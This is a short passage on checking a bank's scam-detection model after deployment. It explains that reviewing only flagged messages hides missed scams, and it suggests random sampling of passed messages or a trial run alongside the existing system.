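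Once the model is in use, the bank faces the same difficulty as the railway. If staff investigate only the messages that the model flags, they will learn which alarms were false but not which scams got through, at least until customers complain. The bank can find missed scams by having staff check a random sample of the messages that the model passed as safe. It could also run the model alongside its existing system for a few weeks before acting on the results, to see whether the model does better.
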